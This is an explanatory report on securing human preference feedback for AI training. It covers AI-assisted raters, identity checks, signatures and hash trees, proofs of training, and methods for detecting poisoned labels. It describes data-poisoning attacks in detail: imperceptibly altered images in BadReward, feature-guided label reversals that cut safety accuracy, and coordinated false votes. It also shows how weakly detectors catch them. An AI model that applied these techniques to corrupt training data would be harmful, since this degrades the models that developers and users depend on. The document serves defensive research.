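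Even a good detector makes many mistakes when the behaviour is rare. For example, a detector might catch 90% of assisted submissions and wrongly flag 5% of the rest. If 1% of 10,000 submissions are assisted, it will correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 495, so about 85% of its flags will be wrong.

Because the problem is concentrated among a few workers, it helps to combine evidence about each worker across many studies, as Sehgal and colleagues recommend. With the same imaginary detector, an honest worker would collect about 5 flags in 100 submissions, and someone who used AI for half of them would collect about 47. This works only if false alarms are spread evenly across workers, but a person whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could be flagged every time. It also requires a lasting link between each worker and her past submissions, and some pipelines discard that link.

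Developers can also watch how raters work. Recording copying and pasting helped Xu and Malkin detect language model use, but when they disabled it on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. Asking participants not to use AI may work better with people who want to cooperate. On Prolific, Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 participants they asked to avoid AI, compared with 8% in the ordinary version, though the difference could partly be chance.

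Proof that a rater is human usually covers only one moment. An identity document shows that a person opened the account, and a CAPTCHA shows that somebody solved a puzzle, though attackers can buy solutions. A cryptographic signature can tie a label to an account, but it can't show what the account's owner consulted before labeling. Software agents that operate a web browser could do the whole job unaided. The agents Xu and Malkin tried often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer, but someone could choose an agent that doesn't.

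### Human labels with a model behind them

Sometimes developers allow raters to use AI. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a set of reward models trained on labels from people and language models. The paper calls the people's work "human annotation", even though the annotators could consult search engines, leading chatbots and specialised models for mathematics or code. To check whether a program was correct, they had a language model run it. Annotators were not allowed to rely completely on language models and were responsible for the final choice.

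The help may have made the labels more accurate. A rater who can run a program will catch errors that she would miss by reading it, and the largest of the reward models beat all earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. But a label marked "human" may no longer be independent of AI. If several annotators ask the same chatbot and accept its mistake, their labels will agree and still be wrong. The error can also spread, because Liu and colleagues used the human labels as examples to guide the language models that labelled further pairs. A useful record would therefore list the tools the annotator used and, ideally, their output.

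For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked 599 people on Prolific to compare pairs of messages written by AI agents. Each rater marked whether a message leaked private information or left out something relevant, chose the better message and explained why. Raters saw an AI-written comparison of the information in the two messages only after submitting these answers, so it could not shape their first judgments. The comparison contained no judgment about privacy, and raters could then revise their answers.

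If a rater answers before seeing the AI's input, the AI can still point out a detail she overlooked, but it can't anchor her initial choice. If the pipeline stores her answers from before and after, developers can also measure how often the AI changed raters' minds, and in which direction. This design doesn't stop a rater from opening a chatbot in another window before she answers.

It also did not keep AI out of the earlier steps. Three language models generated the messages and then screened them in pairs. A pair was kept only if all three models judged that at least one message leaked information and most of them agreed on which message was better. The raters' first judgments were protected, but the raters never saw the pairs that most divided the models.

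### What identity checks cost

Stricter identity checks protect feedback but put the privacy of the people who give it at risk. Users tell chatbots about their health, work and families. If a company attaches a verified name to each vote, anyone who steals the database learns who had those conversations. To reduce this risk, a separate service can check identities and issue each person a random code, so that the pipeline can count one vote per code without receiving names. But the code still links all of one person's votes, and the conversations may reveal who that person is.

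Some people have no suitable document or phone number, and others won't hand theirs over to rate a chatbot. Those who do may also behave differently. Researchers who studied Chatbot Arena warn that requiring a login may change how people use the site. If the missing users would have judged differently, the votes can mislead developers even when all of them are genuine.

Losing honest raters also makes the remaining votes easier to outnumber. If only 10 of the 30 honest users in the earlier example completed the identity check, the attacker would need 11 verified identities to win instead of 31. The check would still be worthwhile, since without it the attacker could win with 50 free accounts. For a company whose ordinary users already outnumber any likely attacker's accounts, the check might do more harm than good.

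A company could accept unverified votes but cap their combined weight, and ask for proof of identity only where a few accounts could decide the result. The experiments with invented animals suggest that false votes are most dangerous on subjects that few honest users ask about, so it would be sensible to ask for proof of identity when an obscure subject gets a sudden run of votes.

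## How can a pipeline show that feedback was not altered before training?

A vote from a real, identified person can still be changed after it is cast and before a model trains on it. An insider might flip labels in the database, or a faulty script might swap the two responses in a pair. Standard cryptography can expose such changes with little computation. Showing that a finished model was trained on the protected records is much harder.

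### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the most widely used, produces 256 bits. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a different one. Nobody has published a practical way to find two records with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can store a record's hash, recompute it before training, and compare the two. If they differ, the record has changed.

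The hash has to cover the whole record. If it covered only the label "A is better", an attacker could reverse the judgment by swapping responses A and B, and the hash would not change. The hashed data should therefore include the prompt, both responses in order, the label, the time, the model version and a number unique to the record. If outsiders will see the hash, the data should also include a long random value. Otherwise, because a preference label has only two possible values, anyone who knew the rest of the record could hash both versions and see which one matched.

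An insider who can edit both a record and its stored hash can change the feedback without the hash revealing it. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. The company's server hashes the record and uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash. Before training, another program recomputes the hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't create them. An insider who flips a label would need the private key to produce a signature that matches the altered record. This works only if the people who can edit the database can't also use the private key, so it makes sense to keep that key on a separate device.

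A signature protects a record only from the moment of signing. If the server signs votes as they arrive, it will also sign a vote that somebody falsified on the user's phone. If a contractor delivers labels in weekly batches and the buyer signs them on delivery, the buyer can't tell from the signature what the contractor did beforehand. Signing each judgment as the rater submits it would start the protection earlier, but the company would then have to issue and secure many more keys.

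### Four records in a hash tree

Separate signatures show nothing about the collection as a whole. A hash tree, also known as a Merkle tree after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, combines the hashes of many records in pairs until only one hash is left. Take four feedback records with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, and let $\Vert$ mean joining two strings end to end:

$$h_{12} = H(h_1 \Vert h_2), \qquad h_{34} = H(h_3 \Vert h_4), \qquad R = H(h_{12} \Vert h_{34})$$

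The developers need to sign only $R$, the root of the tree. Suppose record 3 says that a rater preferred response A, and an intruder changes that preference to B.

| Hash | Computed from | After the change to record 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | Record 1 | Same |
| $h_2$ | Record 2 | Same |
| $h_3$ | Record 3 | Different |
| $h_4$ | Record 4 | Same |
| $h_{12}$ | $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Same |
| $h_{34}$ | $h_3$ and $h_4$ | Different |
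| $R$ | $h_{12}$ and $h_{34}$ | Different |

The root no longer matches the signed one, so the developers know that something has changed. If they kept the original tree, they can also find which record changed. The stored $h_{12}$ still matches, so records 1 and 2 are unchanged. Since the stored $h_{34}$ doesn't match, they compare the two hashes below it and find that record 3 was altered.

An auditor can check one record without seeing the others. To check record 3, she hashes it, requests $h_4$ and $h_{12}$, and computes $h_{34}$ and then $R$, which she compares with the signed root. For a collection of $n$ records, she must request $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes. That is two for four records and 20 for a million, and 20 SHA-256 hashes take up 640 bytes. A paid rater could use the same method to confirm that her own judgment reached the training set unchanged, without seeing anybody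 else's.

### Logs that can only grow

Feedback keeps arriving, so the root keeps changing, and a dishonest operator could pass off a rewritten collection as ordinary growth. An append-only log prevents this by letting anyone check that a new root extends an old one. Suppose four more records join the tree above, and their hashes combine into $h_{5678}$. The new root is

$$R' = H(R \Vert h_{5678})$$

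An auditor who saved $R$ needs only $h_{5678}$ to recompute $R'$. If the result matches the operator's new root, the original four records are still in the log, unaltered and in the same order.

The auditor must be outside the operator's control, because an operator who holds the only copies of the old roots can rewrite the log and the roots together. The operator could also show the auditor and the training team different versions of the log, which they would discover only by comparing roots. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, has used this design since 2013. An AI company could do something similar by sending an outside auditor one root a day, without revealing anything about its users' conversations.

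Permanent logs can conflict with privacy, because a user may ask the company to delete her conversation. The company can avoid most of the problem by putting only hashes in the log and storing the conversations elsewhere. When a user asks for deletion, the company deletes the conversation and the random value that went into its hash, then logs the deletion. The old hash stays in the log, but without the random value nobody can use it to test guesses about what she wrote.

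### What valid signatures leave open

| Event | Signature on each record | Append-only log with outside auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Someone flips a label after signing | Detected | Detected |
| Someone deletes a record | Missed | Detected if the record had reached the log and a saved root covers it |
| Someone submits a genuine record again | Missed | Visible if every record has a unique number |
| A thief signs false records with a stolen key | Missed | Missed, but the thief can't backdate them past a saved root |
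| A user casts a false vote | Missed | Missed |

When an insider deletes votes, the signatures on the remaining ones stay valid. A log exposes the deletion only if it recorded the votes first, so a server can discard unwelcome votes on arrival without leaving a trace in the log. One remedy is to give the user's app a signed receipt for each vote, which someone can later compare with the log.

An attacker can replay a genuine feedback record by submitting it again. Two hundred copies of one real thumbs-up all have valid signatures, so a training program that checks only signatures will count all of them. A unique number inside the signed record lets the program discard the copies, because the attacker can't change the number without invalidating the signature.

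Someone who steals the private key can sign anything, but the log limits the damage because the thief can't insert records before a root that an auditor has already saved. If the developers know when the theft happened, they can discard the later records and keep the earlier ones. Without a log, they might have to distrust everything the key ever signed.

Signatures can't make anyone vote honestly. The votes for invented animals would pass every check in this section. But that attack was much stronger when the researchers wrote the poisoned examples directly into the training set, and signatures would block an intruder without the key from doing that, so they are still worth having.

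### Following feedback through each processing step

Legitimate processing also changes feedback data. Reducing an eight-point rating to a two-way label causes a mismatch with the original hash, just as fraud would. Each step therefore needs its own signed record linking its input data to its output data.

in-toto, an open framework for protecting software as it passes from programmers to users, was designed for this kind of chain. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one and which files it may use. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement with the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A checking program verifies the signatures and confirms that the files leaving one step are the files entering the next. For feedback, the steps might be collection, privacy filtering, the choice of examples and the assembly of training batches. If someone edits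 the data between filtering and selection, the hashes no longer match.

The statements can accurately record a bad step. For example, an insider could quietly change a filtering rule to drop complaints about one topic and still sign the result. The record at least identifies the version of the filter, so an auditor can read the rule or rerun it on the same input. The owner can also require two people to carry out a step separately and produce the same output, so that one dishonest employee can't alter the feedback alone.

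SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how far to trust a record of how someone built a piece of software. The first build level requires a record to exist, the second requires a hosted build service to create and sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the jobs it runs. The last requirement matters for training too, because an engineer who controls a training job shouldn't be able to write the official account of what it did. But SLSA was made for software builds, where the inputs are mainly code, and a high level doesn't show whether a preference label is right.

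Model signing can reveal changes to a model's files after training. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released the first stable version of a signing tool for models in 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. Checking the signature would show that an intruder had replaced a reward model's file, but not what data the original was trained on.

All these records depend on the honesty of whoever runs the training. A company could sign a statement that names a clean dataset and then train on a different one. An auditor could catch this by repeating the training, but she would need the private data and as much computing power as the original run. Small differences in how processors round numbers can also make two runs with the same data and settings produce different results.

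Secure hardware offers a check that needs less computation. A secure enclave is a protected area of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's administrator. When a program starts there, the processor hashes its code and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. An outsider who trusts the manufacturer can then confirm that a particular program ran, provided nobody has extracted the key. Researchers have extracted such keys in laboratory attacks, often with physical access to the machine, and a company that trains its own models has that access to its machines.

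*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that an enclave added 3% to 6% to training time. The enclave held only the software that selected training examples and checked the settings, so this figure does not measure the added time for protecting a whole training run. The model's internal calculations stayed outside the enclave and were covered by mathematical proofs instead.

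### Proofs that training used the committed data

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify a calculation without seeing its private inputs. Before training, the developer commits to the training data, for example by publishing the root of a hash tree. After training, the developer produces a proof that the published process, applied to examples from the committed data, led to the finished model. An auditor can check the proof without seeing the data or the model's parameters. The developer can't substitute other data later without breaking the cryptography behind the commitment.

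*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied such proofs to fine-tuning with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small matrices added to the model. The proof covers the model's prediction, the calculation of how each added parameter should change, and the change itself.

Most of this work is matrix multiplication. The proof system turns the numbers into integers that wrap around at a very large prime, and it represents each matrix as a polynomial whose values include the matrix's entries. If the matrix $C$ really is the product of $A$ and $B$, then for any $u$ and $v$

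$$\tilde{C}(u,v) = \sum_{w} \tilde{A}(u,w)\,\tilde{B}(w,v)$$

where the tilde marks the polynomial for each matrix and $w$ runs over the positions they share. The auditor tests this equation at random points. A wrong entry in $C$ produces a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a random test almost always exposes the error. A further procedure, the sumcheck protocol, spares the auditor from working out the sum herself. Some steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, don't fit this form. For those, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

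Liao and colleagues focus on proving the arithmetic, while Akgül and colleagues also tie it to the training data. In their system, each leaf of the hash tree covers a training example, its source and its processing history. Each step's proof shows that the examples came from the tree. Each step's hash also includes the previous step's hash, so the trainer can't skip or reorder steps. When the researchers deliberately changed the training settings partway through a run, the proofs failed.

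*ZKPROV* (2025) tests a much faster way to link a model to its dataset, using a model trained on 800 medical questions. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) prove a model's test performance instead of its training. The developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the committed model did on them.

| Source | What one proof covers | Model size (parameters) | Time to produce it |
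|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One fine-tuning step on one example | 3 billion to 13 billion | 122–249 seconds, plus 156–554 seconds for commitments |
| Akgül and colleagues | One fine-tuning step | Not stated | 16.8–31.2 seconds |
| *ZKPROV* | The link between a model and its dataset | 8 billion | 0.84 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model's test result | 1.1 billion to 13 billion | 41–131 seconds |

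Checking a proof is quick. It took Liao and colleagues less than 4 seconds even for their largest models, and Akgül and colleagues about 0.18 seconds for a whole run. Producing the proof takes the developer much longer. Meta used a million examples for its Love-reaction reward model. At the speed Liao and colleagues measured for their smallest model, proving one pass through that many examples would take a single graphics processor almost nine years. Using more processors would shorten the wait without reducing the total computation.

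Akgül and colleagues' figures look far better but are hard to interpret. Their standard setting puts 64 examples in each step, which would make their system about a thousand times faster per example than zkLoRA on its smallest model. Their server had up to four graphics processors, which can explain only a small part of the difference. A much smaller model might explain the rest, but they don't name the base model or give its size. They also get the names of some cited researchers wrong. The results from Liao and colleagues, who name all six models they tested, deserve more weight.

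Liang and colleagues say that proving the full training process of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They cite an earlier system that needed 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image network with only about 10 million parameters. Their comparison leaves out zkLoRA, which handles far larger models by training only small matrices added to the model. Proving this kind of fine-tuning may therefore be practical for a small, important dataset, even though proving the full training of a leading model is not.

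Their own method would not reveal an altered vote, because it shows only that a model achieved a certain result on a test, regardless of the data used to train it. A poisoned model can still do well on a test that doesn't cover the poisoned topic. The method's timings also come from adding up separate measurements on synthetic inputs, rather than from timing one complete proof.

None of the four experiments used preference data. Akgül and colleagues describe how their system could handle DPO but report no results for it. DPO would probably require more computation per example, because each pair has two responses and the calculation involves both the model in training and its starting version. Even a complete proof would show only that the model learned from the committed records, including any that an attacker poisoned before the developers published the root.

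### Asking the model where a behaviour came from

A developer who notices a bad behaviour may want to trace it to its source. *DEBUGLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to name the dataset behind an answer. During training, some prompts began with a special marker, and the models learned to add a tag for the example's source when the marker was present. Developers can later put the same marker before a prompt to get the tag, while ordinary users see only the answer.

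The models learned from five datasets in two stages, the second using reinforcement learning. On new questions from the same datasets, both models named the right source about 96% of the time on average. When the researchers turned open questions from two of the datasets into multiple-choice ones, the models still named the source reliably. Methods that compared the answer's text with the training data failed because a one-letter answer gave them almost nothing to compare.

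But a separate classifier with only 1 billion parameters did slightly better on the main test, at about 98%. The datasets covered subjects as different as medical advice and invented authors, so a model could often identify the source from the topic alone. A correct tag therefore doesn't prove that the dataset caused the behaviour. Mo and colleagues also warn that someone could train a model to give false tags, which would make fabricated information seem more credible.

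DebugLM and the cryptographic tools are useful at different points in an investigation. A developer might learn from a tag that a strange answer resembles last month's user feedback, which narrows the search. The tag can't show that anyone altered that feedback, because a flipped label would carry the same dataset tag as an unaltered one. The developer still needs the original hashes to find the altered record.

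Outsiders may have neither the tags nor the training records. In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that zero-knowledge proofs need the trainer's cooperation, which a company accused of using stolen data is unlikely to give. Their audit compares the meaning and vocabulary of a model's answers with those of the disputed dataset. In their tests on medical and legal data, it still worked when the trainer had paraphrased the data to hide its origin. A match can be evidence that a model learned from a whole dataset, but the audit would probably miss a single changed label, which would hardly affect the overall style of the model's answers.

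### Official advice and company practice

The most detailed official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends a signed, append-only database of where data came from and how it changed, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". The agencies say organisations should sign the original data, and whoever revises it should sign the revision. Organisations that permanently alter an item should store the new version as a separate entry. The agencies also recommend secure enclaves for processing.

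The advice lists data for reinforcement learning from human feedback among the datasets that organisations should sign, and it says that user feedback needs the same security as other training data. It also notes that an append-only database may conflict with the need to delete old material. It suggests asking outside suppliers for a formal certificate that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the supplier's ability to find poisoned data, and a buyer of preference labels would learn more from signed records of each rater's work.

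The agencies recommended signatures that can resist attacks by quantum computers, and this has since become more urgent. In December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet, though not in the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers may need to rely on a feedback signature for years. Once attackers can forge the older signatures, nobody can tell a genuine record from a backdated fake, so developers should re-sign their logs' roots under the post-quantum standards before then. They should also choose a finished standard, because Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a newer post-quantum signature scheme that no production system yet relies on.

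AI developers disclose little about how they protect feedback. In a survey of research up to March 2025, Hohensinner and colleagues found that major developers keep the origins of their data and their training processes secret for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company signs its users' votes, who can use the signing keys or whether an independent party holds the old roots, although the company could disclose all this without publishing any conversations.

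## Can poisoned feedback be found or made harmless after collection?

Software can find many careless or biased labels after collection, but the methods tested so far miss most poisoned feedback that an attacker has designed to look normal. Developers can also change the training so that false labels have less effect on the model. This works well against some attacks but makes others worse. When the attack is small, the defence can change the model more than the poison would. If developers learn that a source is bad, provenance records let them undo its effects without identifying each false label.

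### Comparing raters with one another

When several people judge the same items, their disagreements help show who is unreliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example.

For preference labels, a program starts by treating the majority's choice on each pair as the right answer. It measures how often each rater agrees with those answers, then works out the answers again, giving more weight to the raters who agreed more often. It repeats the two steps until the results stop changing. If rater $j$ is right with probability $p_j$ and raters make their mistakes independently, the correct weight is

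$$w_j = \ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j}$$

Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time prefers response A, and two raters who are right 60% of the time prefer B. The first rater has a weight of 2.2 and the others have 0.4 each, so A wins the weighted vote even though more raters preferred B. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the ratings, the chance that A is better is now 80%.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this idea to language models. It estimates the raters' reliability and the true preferences together, then gives more weight in training to pairs with more consistent labels.

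The method needs an honest majority. If most raters collude, the starting answers are wrong and the honest raters look unreliable. The labels are equally likely if every answer is reversed and each $p_j$ becomes $1-p_j$, so only an audit can show that the minority was right.

It also needs several people to rate the same items, but users usually vote on conversations that nobody else has rated. Even where ratings overlap, an attacker who lies about only one topic, say 10 pairs in 1,000, can look 99% reliable.

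Poisoned feedback is also harder to spot in preference data because honest people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that the usual quality checks don't carry over well to this data, since raters differ and no item has a known correct label. Removing unusual raters can therefore change whose values the model learns. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, because the inconsistent ratings leaned in a particular direction.

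According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Anthropic's researchers in 2022 didn't filter raters by how often they agreed and banned only a few whose data was very poor.

### Tracing harm to individual labels

Influence functions judge each label by its effect on the trained model. They estimate how the model's errors on a small set of trusted examples would change if one training example counted slightly more:

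$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,g_{\text{val}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on training pair $i$, and $g_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the trusted set. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far a small change to that loss moves the parameters in each direction. If $\mathcal{I}_i$ is positive, giving pair $i$ more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples, so the label is suspect.

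The matrix has a row and a column for every trained parameter, so it is far too large to invert directly. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an approximation and compressed each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took about 11 hours, and computing the influence scores then took 92 seconds.

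They tested the method on 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data. In one version they reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, and in another they reversed 4.17% to favour flattering ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each version. The trusted sets held 2,629 pairs in which the better response was concise, and 171 in which it was helpful without flattery.

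A common measure of a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the detector ranks a random bad item as more suspicious than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence functions scored 0.80 for the length bias and 0.711 for flattery, while other methods that rank pairs by a score scored about 0.6. At the same rate of false alarms, influence functions also caught more reversed labels than GPT-4o, by 5.3% for length and 14.8% for flattery.

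The method also found errors that nobody had planted. Min and colleagues asked people to check the 100 pairs in the original data that the method ranked most suspicious when it used the trusted set for length. The reviewers judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. Deleting every flagged pair would lose many good labels, so it makes sense to have people check the pairs first.

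Removing suspicious pairs doesn't always improve the model much. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) used 100 trusted pairs to rank about 8,500 comparisons of summaries, then removed the worst 10%. The retrained reward model was 1.5% more accurate, but the gain was not statistically significant.

The trusted set limits what the method can find. Fifty pairs were enough for Min and colleagues, but when they took the trusted pairs from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. They had also planted the biases themselves, so they knew what the trusted pairs should cover, which a developer looking for an unknown attack would not know. If the attack promotes an invented animal or relies on a secret phrase, and no trusted pair mentions either, the poisoned labels will probably have little effect on the trusted examples and get ordinary scores.

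### Looking inside the reward model

Another approach examines what the reward model responds to. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. In this case, at most 64 of 16,384 features were active at once. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name, such as refusing a harmful request.

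The researchers looked for features that were much more active in preferred responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o rated the strongest candidates for relevance to safety, and 32 features remained. To score each response, the researchers added up the activity of the safe features, subtracted that of the unsafe ones and divided by the response's length. They then scored each preference pair by subtracting the rejected response's score from the preferred one's. A very low pair score means that the label favours the less safe response.

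Shi and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 4% of about 102,000 pairs and trained new reward models. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 92.3% to 94.2% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 94.9% to 96.5% for one with 3 billion. Removing a random 4% instead gave 93.0% and 94.3%, respectively. Removing more than 4% by score helped less, perhaps because the extra pairs included unusual but useful examples.

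An attacker could use the same scores to choose which labels to reverse. When the researchers reversed the highest-scoring 5%, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 71.8%, while its score on ordinary chat rose slightly. Reversing 5% at random left safety accuracy at 92.8%.

Under the formula, however, reversing a label also reverses the sign of the pair's score, so the pairs this attacker would choose first would move to the bottom of the ranking, where a defender would look first. Shi and colleagues didn't test this defense, and it works only if the defender computes the scores with a reward model that the attack hasn't corrupted. The defender must also decide which quality to examine, because features that measure safety wouldn't reveal votes for a false news story.

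### Why deliberate poison is harder to find

Random errors are easier to find than poisoned feedback because they contradict other data. If one rater in fifty prefers a rude answer, the other forty-nine labels make the mistake stand out. Some attacks need no false labels. When an attacker does use them, they can choose a topic with few honest labels to contradict the false ones, make the false labels agree with each other, and check in advance that they look ordinary.

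*The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with BadReward, an attack on models that generate images. The attacker contributes pairs of images for honest people to compare, and needs to know which image encoder the reward model uses. The attacker alters the better image in each pair in ways that people hardly notice, so that the encoder treats it as showing something else, such as a bald man when the prompt asks for a chief executive. People choose the better image, and the reward model learns to favour baldness. With 2% of the data poisoned, in most tests more than half of the finished model's images showed the attacker's chosen content.

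Checking the labels again would not stop this attack. In a blind test with three annotators for each pair, the altered image won in 110 of 120 pairs, and the annotators flagged only one as suspicious. Estimating rater reliability would not reveal the problem either, because the raters were honest and agreed with one another.

Duan and colleagues then tried six statistical detectors. Four looked for images or pairs that were unusual in the encoder's representation, and two looked for preferred images that a clean reward model scored unexpectedly low. They set each threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged a fixed share of clean pairs.

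| What the detector examined | Method | AUC | Poison caught at 1% false alarms | Poison caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred image | Distance from typical images | 0.808 | 6.4% | 23.8% |
| Preferred image | Isolation forest | 0.417 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Difference between the images | Distance from typical pairs | 0.529 | 1.1% | 5.3% |
| Difference between the images | Isolation forest | 0.389 | 0.0% | 1.1% |
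| Reward of the preferred image | Unusually low score | 0.657 | 3.0% | 8.6% |
| Gap between the two rewards | Unusually small gap | 0.670 | 1.1% | 4.5% |

An isolation forest is an algorithm that looks for items that are easy to separate from the rest. Here it did worse than guessing.

Suppose 1,000 of 50,000 pairs are poisoned, the same 2% share as in the experiment. If the better of the two reward-based detectors wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, it would remove 86 poisoned pairs and 2,450 clean ones, and the poisoned share would fall from 2% to 1.9%. At the same false alarm rate, even the best of the six detectors would leave 762 poisoned pairs, or 1.6% of the remaining data. In one of the team's tests, where the attacker controlled the labels, the reward model's bias was strongest when the poisoned share was 1.5%, so neither detector would be likely to help much.

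The best detector's result may also be too favourable. The attackers made their images with different software from that used for most of the clean images, so the detector may partly have been recognising the software rather than the poisoning.

Its AUC of 0.808 is almost the same as the 0.80 that Min and colleagues reported for influence functions, yet it caught less than a quarter of the poison. AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would discard half of the clean data, so a detector with a respectable AUC can still catch little poison at a false-alarm rate that a developer would tolerate.

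Duan and colleagues didn't test influence functions or feature-level inspection. Their attack also relies on images, which an attacker can alter in ways people can't see. Text offers less room for invisible changes. The false votes for invented animals in earlier experiments were visible in the text, so a fact-checker who saw the right examples could catch them.

### Training that expects random errors

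If developers can't remove every false label, they can try to make the false ones matter less. Several methods do this by changing the DPO loss. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced one called rDPO, which assumes that each label has the same independent chance $\epsilon$ of being reversed:

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\ell(\text{label as recorded}) - \epsilon\,\ell(\text{label reversed})}{1-2\epsilon}$$

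Let $a$ be the DPO loss for the true label and $b$ the loss for its opposite. With probability $1-\epsilon$ the record is correct, and the numerator of the rDPO loss is $(1-\epsilon)a-\epsilon b$. With probability $\epsilon$ the record is wrong, and the numerator is $(1-\epsilon)b-\epsilon a$. On average, the $b$ terms cancel and the whole fraction equals $a$, the loss without label errors. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as the judge, rDPO produced better answers from noisy labels than ordinary DPO did.

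The developer has to know the error rate $\epsilon$ and assume that it is below one half, meaning that most labels are honest. The errors must also be independent, but an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse will avoid making independent errors.

Dr. DPO, from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), instead gives less weight to pairs on which the model has a high loss, on the assumption that a label the model fits very poorly is probably wrong. But a correct label on a difficult question can also produce a high loss. If poisoned feedback has already changed the model, the honest labels that contradict that feedback may be the ones that lose weight.

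Other methods, such as WDPO and KLDPO, train for the worst case among preferences that differ somewhat from those in the data. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) compares robust methods and distinguishes these two, which guard against a general mismatch between training data and later users, from rDPO and Dr. DPO, which deal with errors in the preference data.

### Limiting the damage of chosen reversals

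In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published two methods for an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse. Both rely on the fixed shift that reversing a label causes in log-linear models, the simplified DPO models with fixed features described earlier.

The reason for that shift is simple. Let $v$ again be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, and let $q$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded preference. The correct label contributes a gradient of $-\beta(1-q)v$, which pushes the model towards the preferred response. The reversed label contributes $+\beta qv$, which pushes it the other way. The difference is

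$$\beta qv + \beta(1-q)v = \beta v$$

and $q$ has dropped out. If the model is already confident in the true preference, the correct label hardly pushes and the reversed one pushes hard. If it isn't, the opposite holds. The total change is the same.

A pair's score is the size of that shift, $s=\beta\lVert v\rVert$. Swapping the two responses changes the direction of $v$ but not its length, so a developer can compute the score even if somebody has reversed the label. The score measures how much harm a reversal could do, not whether the label is false.

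The developer chooses $K$, an upper limit on how many labels an attacker could have reversed. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the $K$ pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. Soft-Trim-K keeps every pair but reduces the weight of the top $K$, with larger reductions for higher scores.

Suppose there are ten pairs, $K=2$, $\beta=1$, and each response has a single feature. Two pairs have a score of 2 and the other eight have a score of 0.4. All the true labels favour a higher value of the feature. The model initially favours neither response in any pair, so each correct label pushes it with a strength of half the pair's score.

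| Training method | Average push with correct labels | Average push after the two most damaging reversals |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.36 | −0.04 |
| Trim-K | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With ordinary DPO, an attacker who reverses the two high-scoring pairs makes the model move slightly in the wrong direction. Trim-K removes those pairs, so the attacker's best option is to reverse two of the others, and the model still moves in the right direction. But the push is only 0.10, compared with 0.36 for clean data without trimming. Trimming accounts for 0.16 of the loss and the surviving reversals for 0.10.

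The general guarantee has the same two parts. With $N$ pairs, scores sorted from highest to lowest as $s_{(1)}, s_{(2)}, \ldots$, and $\delta=s_{(K+1)}$ the highest score that remains, the average gradient differs from the one on clean data by at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{K\delta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}s_{(j)}}{N}}_{\text{damage by the defence}}+\underbrace{\frac{K\delta}{N-K}}_{\text{damage that survives}}$$

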